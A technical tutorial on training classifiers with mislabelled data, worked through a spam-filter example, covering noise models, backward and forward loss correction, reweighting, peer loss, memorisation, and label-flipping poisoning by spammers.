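# Learning from Mislabelled Data: Class-Conditional and Instance-Dependent Noise, Loss Correction, and Deliberate Poisoning

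## Wrong labels: random noise, structured noise and deliberate corruption

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to sort things into classes from examples that include the correct answer, called the label. For instance, an email provider can build a spam filter by collecting old messages, labelling each one as spam or legitimate, and training the filter on them. In any large collection some labels are wrong, and researchers call these errors label noise.

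Wrong labels mostly have ordinary causes. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, list annotators who lack the information they need, experts who make mistakes, tasks on which competent people disagree, and errors in encoding or transmitting data. They cite estimates that encoding errors alone affect about five percent of entries in real databases. They also report that label noise can make predictions less accurate, increase the number of training examples needed, and distort estimates of how common each class is. Some labels are deliberately wrong. For example, a spammer who gets messages into the training data labelled as legitimate can make the filter more likely to accept later spam.

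Since the late 1980s, researchers have developed ways to train on partly wrong labels and still recover the classifier that correct labels would have given. One large family of methods, known as loss correction, models how labels flip and adjusts the training objective to compensate. Any such method needs an assumption about how the errors are distributed.

### Classifiers, risk and posteriors

Let $x$ be an input (here, the content of one message), $Y$ its true class, called the clean label, and $\tilde Y$ its class in the training data, called the noisy label. The two labels usually agree. A classifier assigns a class to every input, and its risk is the probability that it misclassifies a freshly drawn message. The clean risk, measured against $Y$, is the one that matters to the people who receive the mail. The noisy risk, measured against $\tilde Y$, is the only one a provider can estimate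 from the training data alone.

The clean posterior, $p(x) = P(Y = \text{spam} \mid x)$, is the probability that a message with content $x$ really is spam. It often lies strictly between 0 and 1, because suppliers and scammers both write "your invoice is attached". The classifier with the lowest possible clean risk marks a message as spam exactly when $p(x)$ exceeds 0.5. The noisy posterior, $\tilde p(x) = P(\tilde Y = \text{spam} \mid x)$, is the probability that a message with content $x$ is labelled spam. Training on the noisy labels as if they were correct, called noise-ignorant training, estimates $\tilde p$ instead of $p$.

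### A spam filter with 2,000 wrong labels

Take a provider with 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Of the spam, 30% carries the label legitimate. Of the legitimate mail, 10% carries the label spam. The provider sees only the bottom row of this table:

| | Marked spam | Marked legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really spam | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Really legitimate | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
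| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

So 2,000 labels are wrong, and spam looks rarer than it is.

The error rates in the example are invented, but real ones have been measured. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, compared two sets of labels for 80,476 messages from the energy company Enron. The organisers of a spam-filtering contest had labelled the messages carefully, and volunteers on the web later labelled them again. Compared with the organisers' labels, the volunteers marked 10.5% of the legitimate mail as spam and 4.2% of the spam as legitimate. The example's 10% is therefore close to the measured rate, while its 30% is far above the measured 4.2%. Cormack and Kołcz add that labels from a "report spam" button, where the provider counts every unreported message as legitimate, may be worse. A rate of 30% seems plausible there, since many people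 delete spam without reporting it.

These percentages are flip rates: the probability that an example of a given true class carries some other label. With spam as the positive class, $\rho_+ = 0.3$ is the flip rate of positives and $\rho_- = 0.1$ that of negatives. The transition matrix $T$ collects the rates in one table, in which row $i$, column $j$ holds the probability that true class $i$ appears in the data as class $j$:

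$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two classes need two flip rates, and ten classes need ninety. Papers differ in how they lay out the transition matrix that holds these rates. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) puts the true class in the rows, as here, whereas *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts it in the columns. The entries for one true class must add up to 1, so a reader can identify the layout by checking whether the rows or the columns do.

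### Symmetric, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

Noise models differ in what the flip rate may depend on. In the simplest, symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability $\eta$. Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced this model for two classes in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whose bags have been searched. A search sometimes misses contraband, or finds some that another person hid in an innocent traveller's luggage, and the chance of a mistake is the same for everyone. A more ordinary example is a keying error that is equally likely to mislabel spam and legitimate mail. They require $\eta$ to be below one half, because at exactly one half the labels hold no information about the true class.

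Class-conditional noise lets the flip rate depend on the true class and on nothing else:

$$P(\tilde Y = j \mid Y = i, X = x) = P(\tilde Y = j \mid Y = i) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

An everyday cause is forgetting to press the "report spam" button, which mislabels only spam. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied this model for two classes in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, under the condition $\rho_+ + \rho_- < 1$. This condition plays the same role as $\eta < 1/2$ does for symmetric noise. If the rates were 0.7 and 0.3, a message would have a 30% chance of being labelled spam whether or not it was spam, and the labels would again carry no information. One rate can exceed one half as long as the sum stays below 1.

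The running example assumes class-conditional noise. This is a strong assumption, because it means a crude lottery scam and a well-forged invoice have exactly the same 30% chance of being mislabelled as legitimate.

With instance-dependent noise, the flip rates may vary with the input, so $T$ becomes a function $T(x)$ that gives a separate table of flip rates for each possible message. In email, the everyday cause is what Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, call gray mail, meaning messages that some users would reasonably consider spam and others would not. A shop's newsletter, for example, will get more contradictory labels than a lottery scam. Such messages may have no single true class, which makes it less clear what a clean label would be. Kolcz and Cormack (2009), in *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise*, found that errors in spam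 labels depend substantially on content, and that the uniform noise model common in studies of data cleaning seldom holds in practice.

Most work nevertheless assumes class-conditional noise, because a function is much harder to estimate than a table. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) makes this point and adds that researchers had assessed the instance-dependent model only to a limited extent. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix* (2026) still describes the class-conditional assumption as standard, and as effective in practice even where the noise may vary between inputs. Research on spam filtering gives some reason to doubt this. Sculley and Cormack modified spam filters to withstand wrong labels and found that the changes worked against uniform random flips, but that real users' errors remained a difficult problem.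 This is direct evidence against the symmetric model, but it does not show how much a class-conditional model would have helped.

The names for these models can mislead because papers define them differently. Frénay and Kabán call the three models noise completely at random, at random and not at random. Diochnos (2026) uses the same names in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, but classes instance-dependent noise as "at random" and reserves "not at random" for noise from adversaries.

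### How unequal flip rates move the cut-off

Under class-conditional noise the noisy posterior is a simple function of the clean one. A message can carry the label spam in two ways. Either it is spam and its label survived, or it is legitimate and its label flipped. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$\tilde p(x) = (1 - \rho_+)\,p(x) + \rho_-\,(1 - p(x)) = \rho_- + (1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-)\,p(x),$$

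which in the example is

$$\tilde p(x) = 0.7\,p(x) + 0.1\,(1 - p(x)) = 0.1 + 0.6\,p(x).$$

The derivation uses the class-conditional assumption once, when it puts the same 0.7 and 0.1 into the formula for every message.

The noise compresses the range of probabilities to the interval from 0.1 to 0.7, so even a message that is certainly spam has only a 70% chance of being labelled spam. The correct cut-off, $p(x) = 0.5$, now corresponds to $\tilde p(x) = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$. A learner that ignores the noise and keeps the cut-off at 0.5 will call a message spam only when $0.1 + 0.6\,p(x) > 0.5$, that is, when $p(x)$ exceeds two thirds. Natarajan and colleagues prove that, in general, the best classifier for the noisy labels thresholds the clean posterior at $(1/2 - \rho_-)/(1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-)$ instead of at one half.

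The learner therefore classifies every message with a clean spam probability between 0.5 and 0.67 as legitimate, even though it is more likely to be spam. Suppose 100 messages each have a clean spam probability of 0.6. Sixty are spam, and 42 of those are labelled spam. The other 40 are legitimate, and 4 of those are labelled spam. Only 46 of the 100 messages are labelled spam, so the learner classifies the whole group as legitimate and makes 60 mistakes, when the best possible classifier would make 40. More data of the same kind will not help, because it only makes the estimate of 46% more precise.

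The overall harm depends on how many messages fall in the band, where the class is ambiguous. If content settled the class of nearly every message, $p(x)$ would usually be close to 0 or 1, almost no messages would lie between 0.5 and 0.67, and noise-ignorant training would do little harm given enough data. A provider who knows both flip rates can correct for the noise by lowering the cut-off to 0.4.

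### Why symmetric noise preserves the ranking

Equal flip rates do not move the cut-off. If both rates were 0.2, which would also produce 2,000 wrong labels, then $\tilde p(x) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p(x)$, and this equals 0.5 exactly when $p(x)$ does. In 1988, Angluin and Laird found a more general result that applies to every classifier, not just the best one.

Let a classifier have clean risk $R$. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: when it is wrong and the label is right, with probability $R(1 - \eta)$, or when it is right and the label has flipped, with probability $(1 - R)\eta$. Hence

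$$\text{noisy risk} = R(1 - \eta) + (1 - R)\,\eta = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,R.$$

Because $\eta$ is below one half, $1 - 2\eta$ is positive, and the noisy risk increases linearly with the clean risk. The better of two classifiers on clean labels is also better, in expectation, on noisy ones. At $\eta = 0.2$, a perfect filter has a noisy risk of 20%, a filter with a clean risk of 5% has 23%, and one with 10% has 26%. The noisy risks are much higher than the clean ones, but they rank the filters correctly. A learner can therefore pick the classifier that disagrees least with the noisy labels without knowing which labels are wrong.

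Label noise increases the amount of data needed. The gap between those two filters has shrunk from five points to three, and smaller gaps take more examples to detect. In the version of Angluin and Laird's theorem that Diochnos proves, the sufficient number of examples grows with $1/(1 - 2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the learner's upper bound on the noise rate. This factor is about 2.8 at $\eta = 0.2$ and 25 at $\eta = 0.4$.

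The identity applies only to the count of mistakes. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, so practical training minimises a smoother penalty, which may not preserve the ranking. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that boosting, a technique for combining many weak classifiers, is ill-suited even to random flips when it uses a convex penalty. The identity also requires equal flip rates. Labelling all 100 ambiguous messages above as spam produces 40 real mistakes and 54 disagreements with the noisy labels, while labelling them all as legitimate produces 60 and 46, so the worse answer has fewer disagreements.

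### Noise and poisoning

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning in two ways. Under noise, a random process selects the examples that can be corrupted, whereas under poisoning the adversary chooses them. The poisoner also has a limit on the number of changes, fixed from the start, while under noise opportunities to corrupt examples arise at some rate, with no fixed limit on changes.

An older result explains why malice is not on that list. In the model called malicious classification noise, a coin toss for each example decides whether an adversary may change its label, and the adversary then chooses whether to flip it. Diochnos presents Sloan's theorem that any number of examples that is enough under random flips at the same rate is also enough here. If the adversary flipped every label available to him, the result would be ordinary symmetric noise. Each label he leaves alone removes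 one disagreement with the true classifier and at most one with any rival, so his choices can only help the learner.

The theorem assumes that some available classifier makes no mistakes on clean data. That assumption fails where the classes overlap, and an adversary who flips only spam labels then shifts the cut-off by making the flip rates unequal. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can change only labels. Kearns and Li showed that if he can replace the whole message on his turn, no learner can guarantee an error below 10% once his turns reach about 9% of the examples.

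Poisoning differs because an adversary can concentrate the flips. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives a typical formal model, in which the adversary sees the entire training sample and the one example on which the learner will be tested, and may then alter up to a fixed fraction of the sample. Diochnos gives a simpler case, in which an adversary can push a learner that minimises disagreements to a given error rate by corrupting a fraction of the labels slightly larger than half that rate.

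Suppose the other labels in the spam collection are correct and the filter gives every message in a campaign that campaign's majority label. A poisoner picks a campaign of 990 spam messages and marks 496 of them legitimate. That is a majority, so the filter lets all 990 through. Flipping about 5% of the collection's labels has caused errors on almost 10% of its messages. Random flips at a rate of 30% would have mislabelled only about 297 of the 990, and the filter would still have blocked the campaign.

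Spammers corrupt labels in practice. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where bots used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) of Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter with mass "not spam" reports.

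Such votes cause spam to be labelled as legitimate mail, and so do lazy users. The 1,500 mislabelled spam messages in the example could come from either source or both, and the flip rate would still be 0.3. Researchers have not always distinguished between the two. Natarajan and colleagues introduce noisy labels as the work of an adversary who has deliberately corrupted them, but then analyse flips that occur independently at random. The proofs for random noise do not establish whether methods built for it still find the right classifier when a poisoner chooses the flips, either to pass for ordinary noise or to exploit the assumption that the noise is ordinary.

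## Correcting the loss when the flip rates are known

Suppose the provider knows both flip rates, for instance because staff have rechecked a sample of the labels. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 then corrects the decisions of any filter that accurately estimates the noisy posterior. Loss correction instead changes the training so that the filter estimates the clean posterior directly. It also works for problems with many classes, which have no single cut-off to move.

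A loss is a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Training adjusts the filter to minimize the average loss over the training messages. A filter that outputs probabilities is usually trained on the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the labelled class. If the filter gives a message an 80% chance of being spam, the loss is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ when the label is spam and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ when the label is legitimate.

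### Backward correction for two classes

This average is misleading when labels are noisy. A real spam message that the filter scores at 0.8 should have a loss of 0.22, but there is a 30% chance that its label has flipped, which raises the loss to 1.61. Natarajan and colleagues replace the two ordinary losses with two corrected ones, chosen so that their average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

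Write $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ for the ordinary losses of a prediction under the labels spam and legitimate, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ for the corrected losses. The average corrected loss of a real spam message should equal $\ell_+$, and that of a real legitimate message should equal $\ell_-$:

$$(1-\rho_+)\,c_+ + \rho_+\,c_- = \ell_+, \qquad \rho_-\,c_+ + (1-\rho_-)\,c_- = \ell_-.$$

These are two equations in two unknowns. Multiplying the left one by $1-\rho_-$, the right one by $\rho_+$, and subtracting removes $c_-$. The same steps with the roles exchanged remove $c_+$. The result is

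$$c_+ = \frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell_+ - \rho_+\,\ell_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}, \qquad c_- = \frac{(1-\rho_+)\,\ell_- - \rho_-\,\ell_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

For the message scored at 0.8, the numbers are:

| Label on the message | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| Legitimate | 1.61 | 1.84 |

If the message really is spam, its average corrected loss is $0.7 \times (-0.47) + 0.3 \times 1.84 = 0.22$. If it really is legitimate, the average is $0.1 \times (-0.47) + 0.9 \times 1.84 = 1.61$. Each average matches the ordinary loss under the true label, so the corrected loss is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss.

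With these flip rates the formulas reduce to $c_+ = 1.5\,\ell_+ - 0.5\,\ell_-$ and $c_- = \tfrac{7}{6}\,\ell_- - \tfrac{1}{6}\,\ell_+$. A message marked spam counts as one and a half spam messages and minus half a legitimate one. A message marked legitimate counts as seven sixths of a legitimate message and minus one sixth of a spam message. For the whole collection, these weights give $1.5 \times 4{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{6} \times 6{,}000 = 5{,}000$ spam messages, which is the true number. For the 100 ambiguous messages, of which 46 are labelled spam, they give $1.5 \times 46 - \tfrac{1}{6} \times 54 = 60$, which is also correct.

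The derivation assumes that all messages in a class have the same flip rates, as class-conditional noise requires. It also assumes that the prediction for a message does not depend on whether its label was flipped, which is no longer true once a network has memorised its training labels.

Because the estimate is unbiased for every classifier, minimising the average corrected loss with enough data finds the best classifier in the provider's chosen family, even if no classifier in that family can represent the clean posterior exactly. On synthetic data with overlapping classes, Natarajan and colleagues' methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

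### Backward correction for many classes

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the estimator to any number of classes. Put the losses of one prediction under each possible label into a column $\ell$. The corrected losses are

$$\ell^{\leftarrow} = T^{-1}\ell .$$

An example of true class $i$ receives label $j$ with probability $T_{ij}$, so its average corrected loss is the $i$-th entry of $T\,T^{-1}\ell = \ell$, which is its clean loss. The method is called "backward" because multiplying by $T^{-1}$ takes one step back through the noise. It requires $T$ to be invertible, which for two classes means $\rho_+ + \rho_- \neq 1$.

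In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), Van Rooyen and Williamson placed the same estimator in a general theory of corrupted data. In one of their examples, which agrees with Angluin and Laird's result, the corrected count of mistakes under symmetric noise is the ordinary count, rescaled and shifted.

### Variance and negative losses

An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one if it varies too much. Subtracting the two formulas gives

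$$c_+ - c_- = \frac{\ell_+ - \ell_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

A flipped label therefore changes the corrected loss more than the ordinary loss. In the example, the change grows from 1.39 to 2.31. For a real spam message scored at 0.8, the corrected loss has mean 0.22 and standard deviation about 1.06. The average over 100 such messages still has a standard deviation of 0.11, half the loss being estimated. If both flip rates were 0.45, the denominator would be 0.1 and the change would be 13.9.

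The same denominator appears in Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee, which bounds how far the chosen classifier can fall short of the best one in its family. The part of the bound that reflects the size of the family is proportional to $1/(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)$, and for simple families it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Keeping this part as small as it would be with clean labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as many messages in the example, the same factor as for symmetric noise at 20%, and 100 times as many when both rates are 0.45.

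Negative losses cause a separate problem. An ordinary log loss never falls below zero, so it drops little when a filter becomes more certain about a message it already classifies as labelled. The corrected loss has no lower limit. For a message marked spam, it is −0.47 at a predicted spam probability of 0.8, −2.29 at 0.99 and −6.91 at 0.999999. If many similar messages share a prediction, the ones marked legitimate keep it from becoming too extreme. A network flexible enough to give each message its own prediction has no such check, so it can lower its training loss indefinitely by becoming more certain of labels that may be wrong.

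For simple filters the negative values do little harm. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected log loss stays convex, so a linear filter trained on it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The corrected squared loss is also convex. The corrected hinge loss, which would be used for support vector machines, is not, so they minimise a convex approximation instead. For deep networks, Patrini and colleagues suspect that the problem is the inverse matrix, whose entries can differ by orders of magnitude and make the corrected losses hard to minimise. They suggest mixing $T$ with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise than there is.

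### Forward correction

Forward correction avoids the inverse by applying the noise to the predictions. The filter outputs its estimate $q$ of the clean probability of spam, and training then converts $q$ into the probability that such a message would carry the label spam:

$$\tilde q = (1-\rho_+)\,q + \rho_-\,(1-q).$$

For a prediction of 0.8, this gives $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.58$. Training compares 0.58 with the noisy label, so the loss is $-\ln 0.58 = 0.54$ if the message is labelled spam and $-\ln 0.42 = 0.87$ if it is labelled legitimate. With many classes, the predicted probability of label $j$ is $\sum_i T_{ij}\,q_i$, and the loss is its negative logarithm. After training, the provider discards the conversion and uses $q$.

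The log loss is proper, meaning that the prediction with the lowest average loss is the true probability of the label. Here the labels are noisy, so the best value of $\tilde q$ for messages with content $x$ is the noisy posterior $\tilde p(x)$. Under class-conditional noise, $\tilde p(x) = 0.1 + 0.6\,p(x)$ and $\tilde q = 0.1 + 0.6\,q$, so the two are equal exactly when $q = p(x)$. Of the 100 ambiguous messages, 46% are labelled spam, and solving $0.1 + 0.6\,q = 0.46$ gives $q = 0.6$. Patrini and colleagues prove the same result for any number of classes, provided that $T$ is invertible, although training does not require computing the inverse.

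This guarantee is weaker than that of backward correction because the forward loss does not estimate the clean loss. A real spam message scored at 0.8 has an average forward loss of $0.7 \times 0.54 + 0.3 \times 0.87 = 0.64$, compared with a clean loss of 0.22. The two losses share only the location of their minimum, and the argument for this assumes that the filter can represent the clean posterior. If the filter is too simple to do so, forward correction may not select the best filter available.

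In exchange, the loss on any message stays between zero and $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$, because $\tilde q$ always lies between 0.1 and 0.7.

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on images whose labels they had flipped themselves, so that they knew $T$. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Flips went from one class to a similar one, such as cat to dog. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images, in percent, with a 14-layer network for CIFAR-10:

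| Data and flip rate of the affected classes | No correction | Backward | Forward | Trained without added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60% | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 57.6 | 75.2 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

Forward correction recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Backward correction recovered much less on the photographs, and at a 20% flip rate on CIFAR-100 it did worse than no correction. Both methods used the true matrix of flip rates, so estimation error cannot explain the difference. The CIFAR results come from single runs, but the gaps are large.

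### Reweighting the examples

Another option keeps the ordinary loss and gives the examples different weights. In Natarajan and colleagues' version, the weights depend only on the label. A mistake on a message marked spam costs $1-\alpha$ and a mistake on a message marked legitimate costs $\alpha$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\rho_+ + \rho_-}{2}.$$

In the example $\alpha$ is 0.4, equal to the corrected cut-off. Calling the 100 ambiguous messages spam gives a weighted loss of $54 \times 0.4 = 21.6$, and calling them legitimate gives $46 \times 0.6 = 27.6$, so the filter now makes the right choice. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the weighted noisy risk equals a constant plus $(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)/2$ times the clean risk. With weighting, classifiers are therefore ranked correctly even when the flip rates are unequal, as they already are under symmetric noise without it. All weights are positive,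 so a convex loss stays convex. The provider can tune $\alpha$ as a single parameter by cross-validation, without knowing either flip rate.

Importance reweighting, a general technique from statistics, lets the weight vary with the message. Each example receives the weight $P(Y = \tilde y \mid x)/P(\tilde Y = \tilde y \mid x)$, the clean probability of its label divided by the noisy probability. Among the ambiguous messages, those marked spam get $0.6/0.46 = 1.30$ and those marked legitimate get $0.4/0.54 = 0.74$. The 46 messages marked spam then count as 60, and the 54 marked legitimate count as 40. The average weighted loss equals the clean loss, as with backward correction, but no weight is negative. However, the provider must first estimate the noisy posterior for every message.

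### Losses that need no flip rates

Some losses tolerate noise without any correction. A loss is symmetric if its values under the two labels always add up to the same constant $C$. The absolute error is an example: a prediction of 0.8 costs 0.2 under the label spam and 0.8 under the label legitimate. If symmetric noise flips each label with probability $\eta$, the average noisy loss of an example whose clean loss is $\ell$ is

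$$(1-\eta)\,\ell + \eta\,(C-\ell) = \eta\,C + (1-2\eta)\,\ell .$$

This is Angluin and Laird's identity with a loss in place of the count of mistakes, so nobody needs to know $\eta$.

The argument fails when the flip rates are unequal. On the 100 ambiguous messages, the absolute error is smallest when the filter predicts the more common label, legitimate, so it makes the same 60 mistakes as before. Ghosh and colleagues, in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014), prove tolerance to non-uniform noise only where the classes do not overlap. For class-conditional noise in general, they bring the flip rates back into the loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), add that the commonly used convex losses do not meet the symmetry condition.

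Networks trained with symmetric losses can also learn too little. At the start of training with 100 classes, a network gives each class a probability of about 1%. The gradient of the absolute error shrinks in proportion to that probability, so it is roughly a hundred times weaker than that of the log loss. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, compared the two losses on images with 40% symmetric noise. The absolute error gave higher accuracy than the log loss on CIFAR-10 (78.9% against 59.9%) but lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 (7.6% against 35.3%).

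Peer loss, which Liu and Guo introduced in 2020, handles unequal flip rates without knowing them. For each training message it takes the ordinary loss and subtracts the loss of a random mismatch, in which the prediction for one randomly drawn message meets the label of another:

$$\ell_{\text{peer}} = \ell\big(h(x), \tilde y\big) - \ell\big(h(x'), \tilde y''\big).$$

The subtracted term measures how often the filter would agree with the labels by luck. Take the count of mistakes as the loss, and suppose that half the mail is spam. Under class-conditional noise the average peer loss is then

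$$(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\left(R - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $R$ is the clean risk. A perfect filter in the example disagrees with 20% of the noisy labels and with 50% of randomly paired ones, which gives $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3 = 0.6 \times (0 - 0.5)$. A filter that lets everything through scores $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$, which is $0.6 \times (0.5 - 0.5)$. The unknown factor is positive and the same for all filters, so it does not affect their ranking. If spam were much rarer than legitimate mail, peer loss would rank filters by the average of their accuracies on the two classes instead of by their overall accuracy.

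When peer loss uses the log loss instead of counting mistakes, it also discourages a network from reproducing the noisy labels. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, shows that it pushes the network towards confident predictions. These predictions are usually right for kinds of input that are common in the training data, but have a substantial chance of being wrong for rare ones.

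### Forward correction with the true matrix

Until recently, many researchers blamed disappointing results from loss correction on errors in the estimated matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*. They flipped labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and gave forward correction the same matrix they had used to flip them. They trained an 18-layer network for 800 epochs (passes through the 50,000 training images), compared with 120 in their standard training.

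Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose early in training, when forward correction clearly beat uncorrected training, by more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Accuracy then fell, and by the end forward correction was no better than uncorrected training.

This seems to contradict Patrini and colleagues, whose forward correction kept 68.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 while uncorrected training fell to 17.1%. But they stopped after 150 epochs, and their 60% flips sent most images of a class to one particular wrong class. Such noise is unusually easy to undo because the network can use the known matrix to translate the label back. Toner and Storkey used 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and got an intermediate result, with 75.1% accuracy for forward correction against 59.9% without correction. Forward correction can evidently help for a while, but how long depends on the noise and the length of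 training.

### Why memorisation defeats the correction

Large networks can memorise, that is, fit every training label individually, including the wrong ones. They tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before the exceptions. Feng and colleagues attribute both the early peak and the later collapse to this order.

The correction works on averages. When a filter gives the 100 ambiguous messages a common prediction, the correction uses only the number labelled spam, 46, and recovers 60% from it. Once a network gives each message its own prediction, each prediction has only one label and there is nothing to average, so training favours whichever prediction makes that label most probable.

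For a message marked spam, the forward probability of the label is $0.7\,q + 0.1\,(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 1$. For a message marked legitimate, it is $0.3\,q + 0.9\,(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 0$. A network that minimises the forward loss on each message separately therefore repeats the noisy labels, as an uncorrected network would, and misclassifies 2,000 of the 10,000 training messages. With two classes, it repeats the noisy labels whenever the flip rates add up to less than 1.

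Feng and colleagues show that, in general, the memorising network predicts for each label $j$ the class most likely to produce $j$, which is the class with the largest entry in column $j$ of $T$. Under symmetric noise this is always class $j$ itself, and they prove that corrected and uncorrected networks then end at approximately the same accuracy, which is $1-\eta$ where the classes barely overlap. At 40% noise that is 60%, very close to the 59.9% Toner and Storkey measured without correction.

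Forward correction can do better or worse under other matrices. With Patrini and colleagues' 60% flips on CIFAR-100, the rule maps 60% of the labels back to the true class, whereas copying the labels gets 40% right. Feng and colleagues also construct a three-class matrix under which the network maps the label "dog" to "bird" even when the animal is a dog.

The pull that each label exerts during training shows why the collapse takes time. For uncorrected training, a message marked legitimate has a target of 0. Forward correction replaces this with the probability that the message is spam given its label and the current prediction, which at 0.8 is

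$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.57 .$$

The pull is weaker, but for a message marked legitimate the target is always below the current prediction. The target is 0.25 at a prediction of 0.5 and 0.08 at 0.2, so training on that message alone drives its prediction to 0. When a group of messages shares a prediction, those marked spam balance this pull. If the 100 ambiguous messages all have a prediction of 0.6, the target is 0.91 for those marked spam and 0.33 for those marked legitimate, and the average target is 0.6. Feng and colleagues call the weaker pull an illusion because it delays memorisation without preventing it.

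Backward correction fails for a related reason, which Liu calls the memorisation paradox. The proof that the corrected loss is unbiased holds the prediction fixed while the label varies, but the predictions of a network that has memorised its labels depend on those labels. Suppose it scores every spam message marked spam at 0.99 and every spam message marked legitimate at 0.01. Averaged over the spam, the clean loss of these predictions is 1.39, which is poor, but the supposedly unbiased estimate is −1.83, which looks excellent. Feng and colleagues left backward correction out of their main analysis because its loss has no lower limit.

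The damage is greatest for kinds of message that are rare in the training data. If a legitimate newsletter appears twice, there is an 18% chance that exactly one copy is marked spam. Copying the labels then gives a spam probability of 0.5, while correction gives $(0.5 - 0.1)/0.6 = 0.67$, which is further from the truth. If the newsletter appears 20 times, correction makes the estimate worse only when more than a quarter of the copies are marked spam, which has a probability of about 1%. Liu proves that, in general, correction very probably beats copying for inputs that appear often, but has a substantial chance of doing worse for those that appear only a few times.

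Noisy labels also hold less information than clean ones, whatever the training method. Feng and colleagues prove this and test its effect on accuracy by giving each CIFAR-10 image up to ten independent noisy labels. With the true matrix, accuracy rose steadily with the number of labels and approached that of an idealised method that discards every wrong label and keeps every right one.

### Recognising and limiting memorisation

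A provider without clean test labels cannot watch the accuracy curve fall, but can use the training loss as a warning. Even a perfect filter cannot predict random flips, so its forward loss stays above zero. If content determined the class of every message, a perfect filter would have an average loss of 0.61 on the spam and 0.33 on the legitimate mail, or 0.47 overall, and any overlap between the classes would raise this figure. A network that has memorised the labels can reach 0.21. Chance would move the average over 10,000 messages by only about 0.005, so a training loss well below 0.47 means that the network has fitted the flips. Toner and Storkey give the corresponding numbers for two classes with 40% symmetric noise, where a perfect model has a loss of 0.673 and forward correction allows a loss as low as 0.511.

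Agreement with the noisy labels can also reveal memorisation. In the example, 20% of labels have flipped at random, so no filter can be expected to match more than 80% of new noisy labels. If agreement reaches 95% on the training messages but stays near 80% on held-out messages, the difference is due to memorisation.

The provider can also use messages kept out of training to decide when to stop. The network cannot have memorised their labels, so the proofs apply to them, and their average forward loss reaches its minimum at the clean posterior. Patrini and colleagues held out 10% of their noisy training data for this kind of validation. The backward formula can also estimate the clean error rate from these messages without any clean labels. With 1,000 held-out messages, the standard deviation of this estimate from the flips alone is about two percentage points, which is precise enough to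 detect a collapse but not to distinguish between two good filters. Stopping early keeps the peak that Feng and colleagues observed, but it also stops the network from learning more rare but genuine patterns.

Toner and Storkey build the floor into training by replacing the average loss on each batch with its distance from the floor, so that training raises the loss whenever it falls below the floor. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, this raised the accuracy of forward correction from 75.1% to 82.2%. It raised the accuracy of uncorrected training from 59.9% to 76.0%, slightly above forward correction without a floor. Across all their losses and datasets, the floor helped in 82% of cases.

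Their floor requires only the average noise rate because they compute it as if the noise were symmetric, which makes it too high for other kinds of noise. The error is small for the provider's 20% average, where the floor is 0.50 instead of 0.47. But on CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels flipped among similar classes, the floor lowered the accuracy of uncorrected training from 42.4% to 34.7%.

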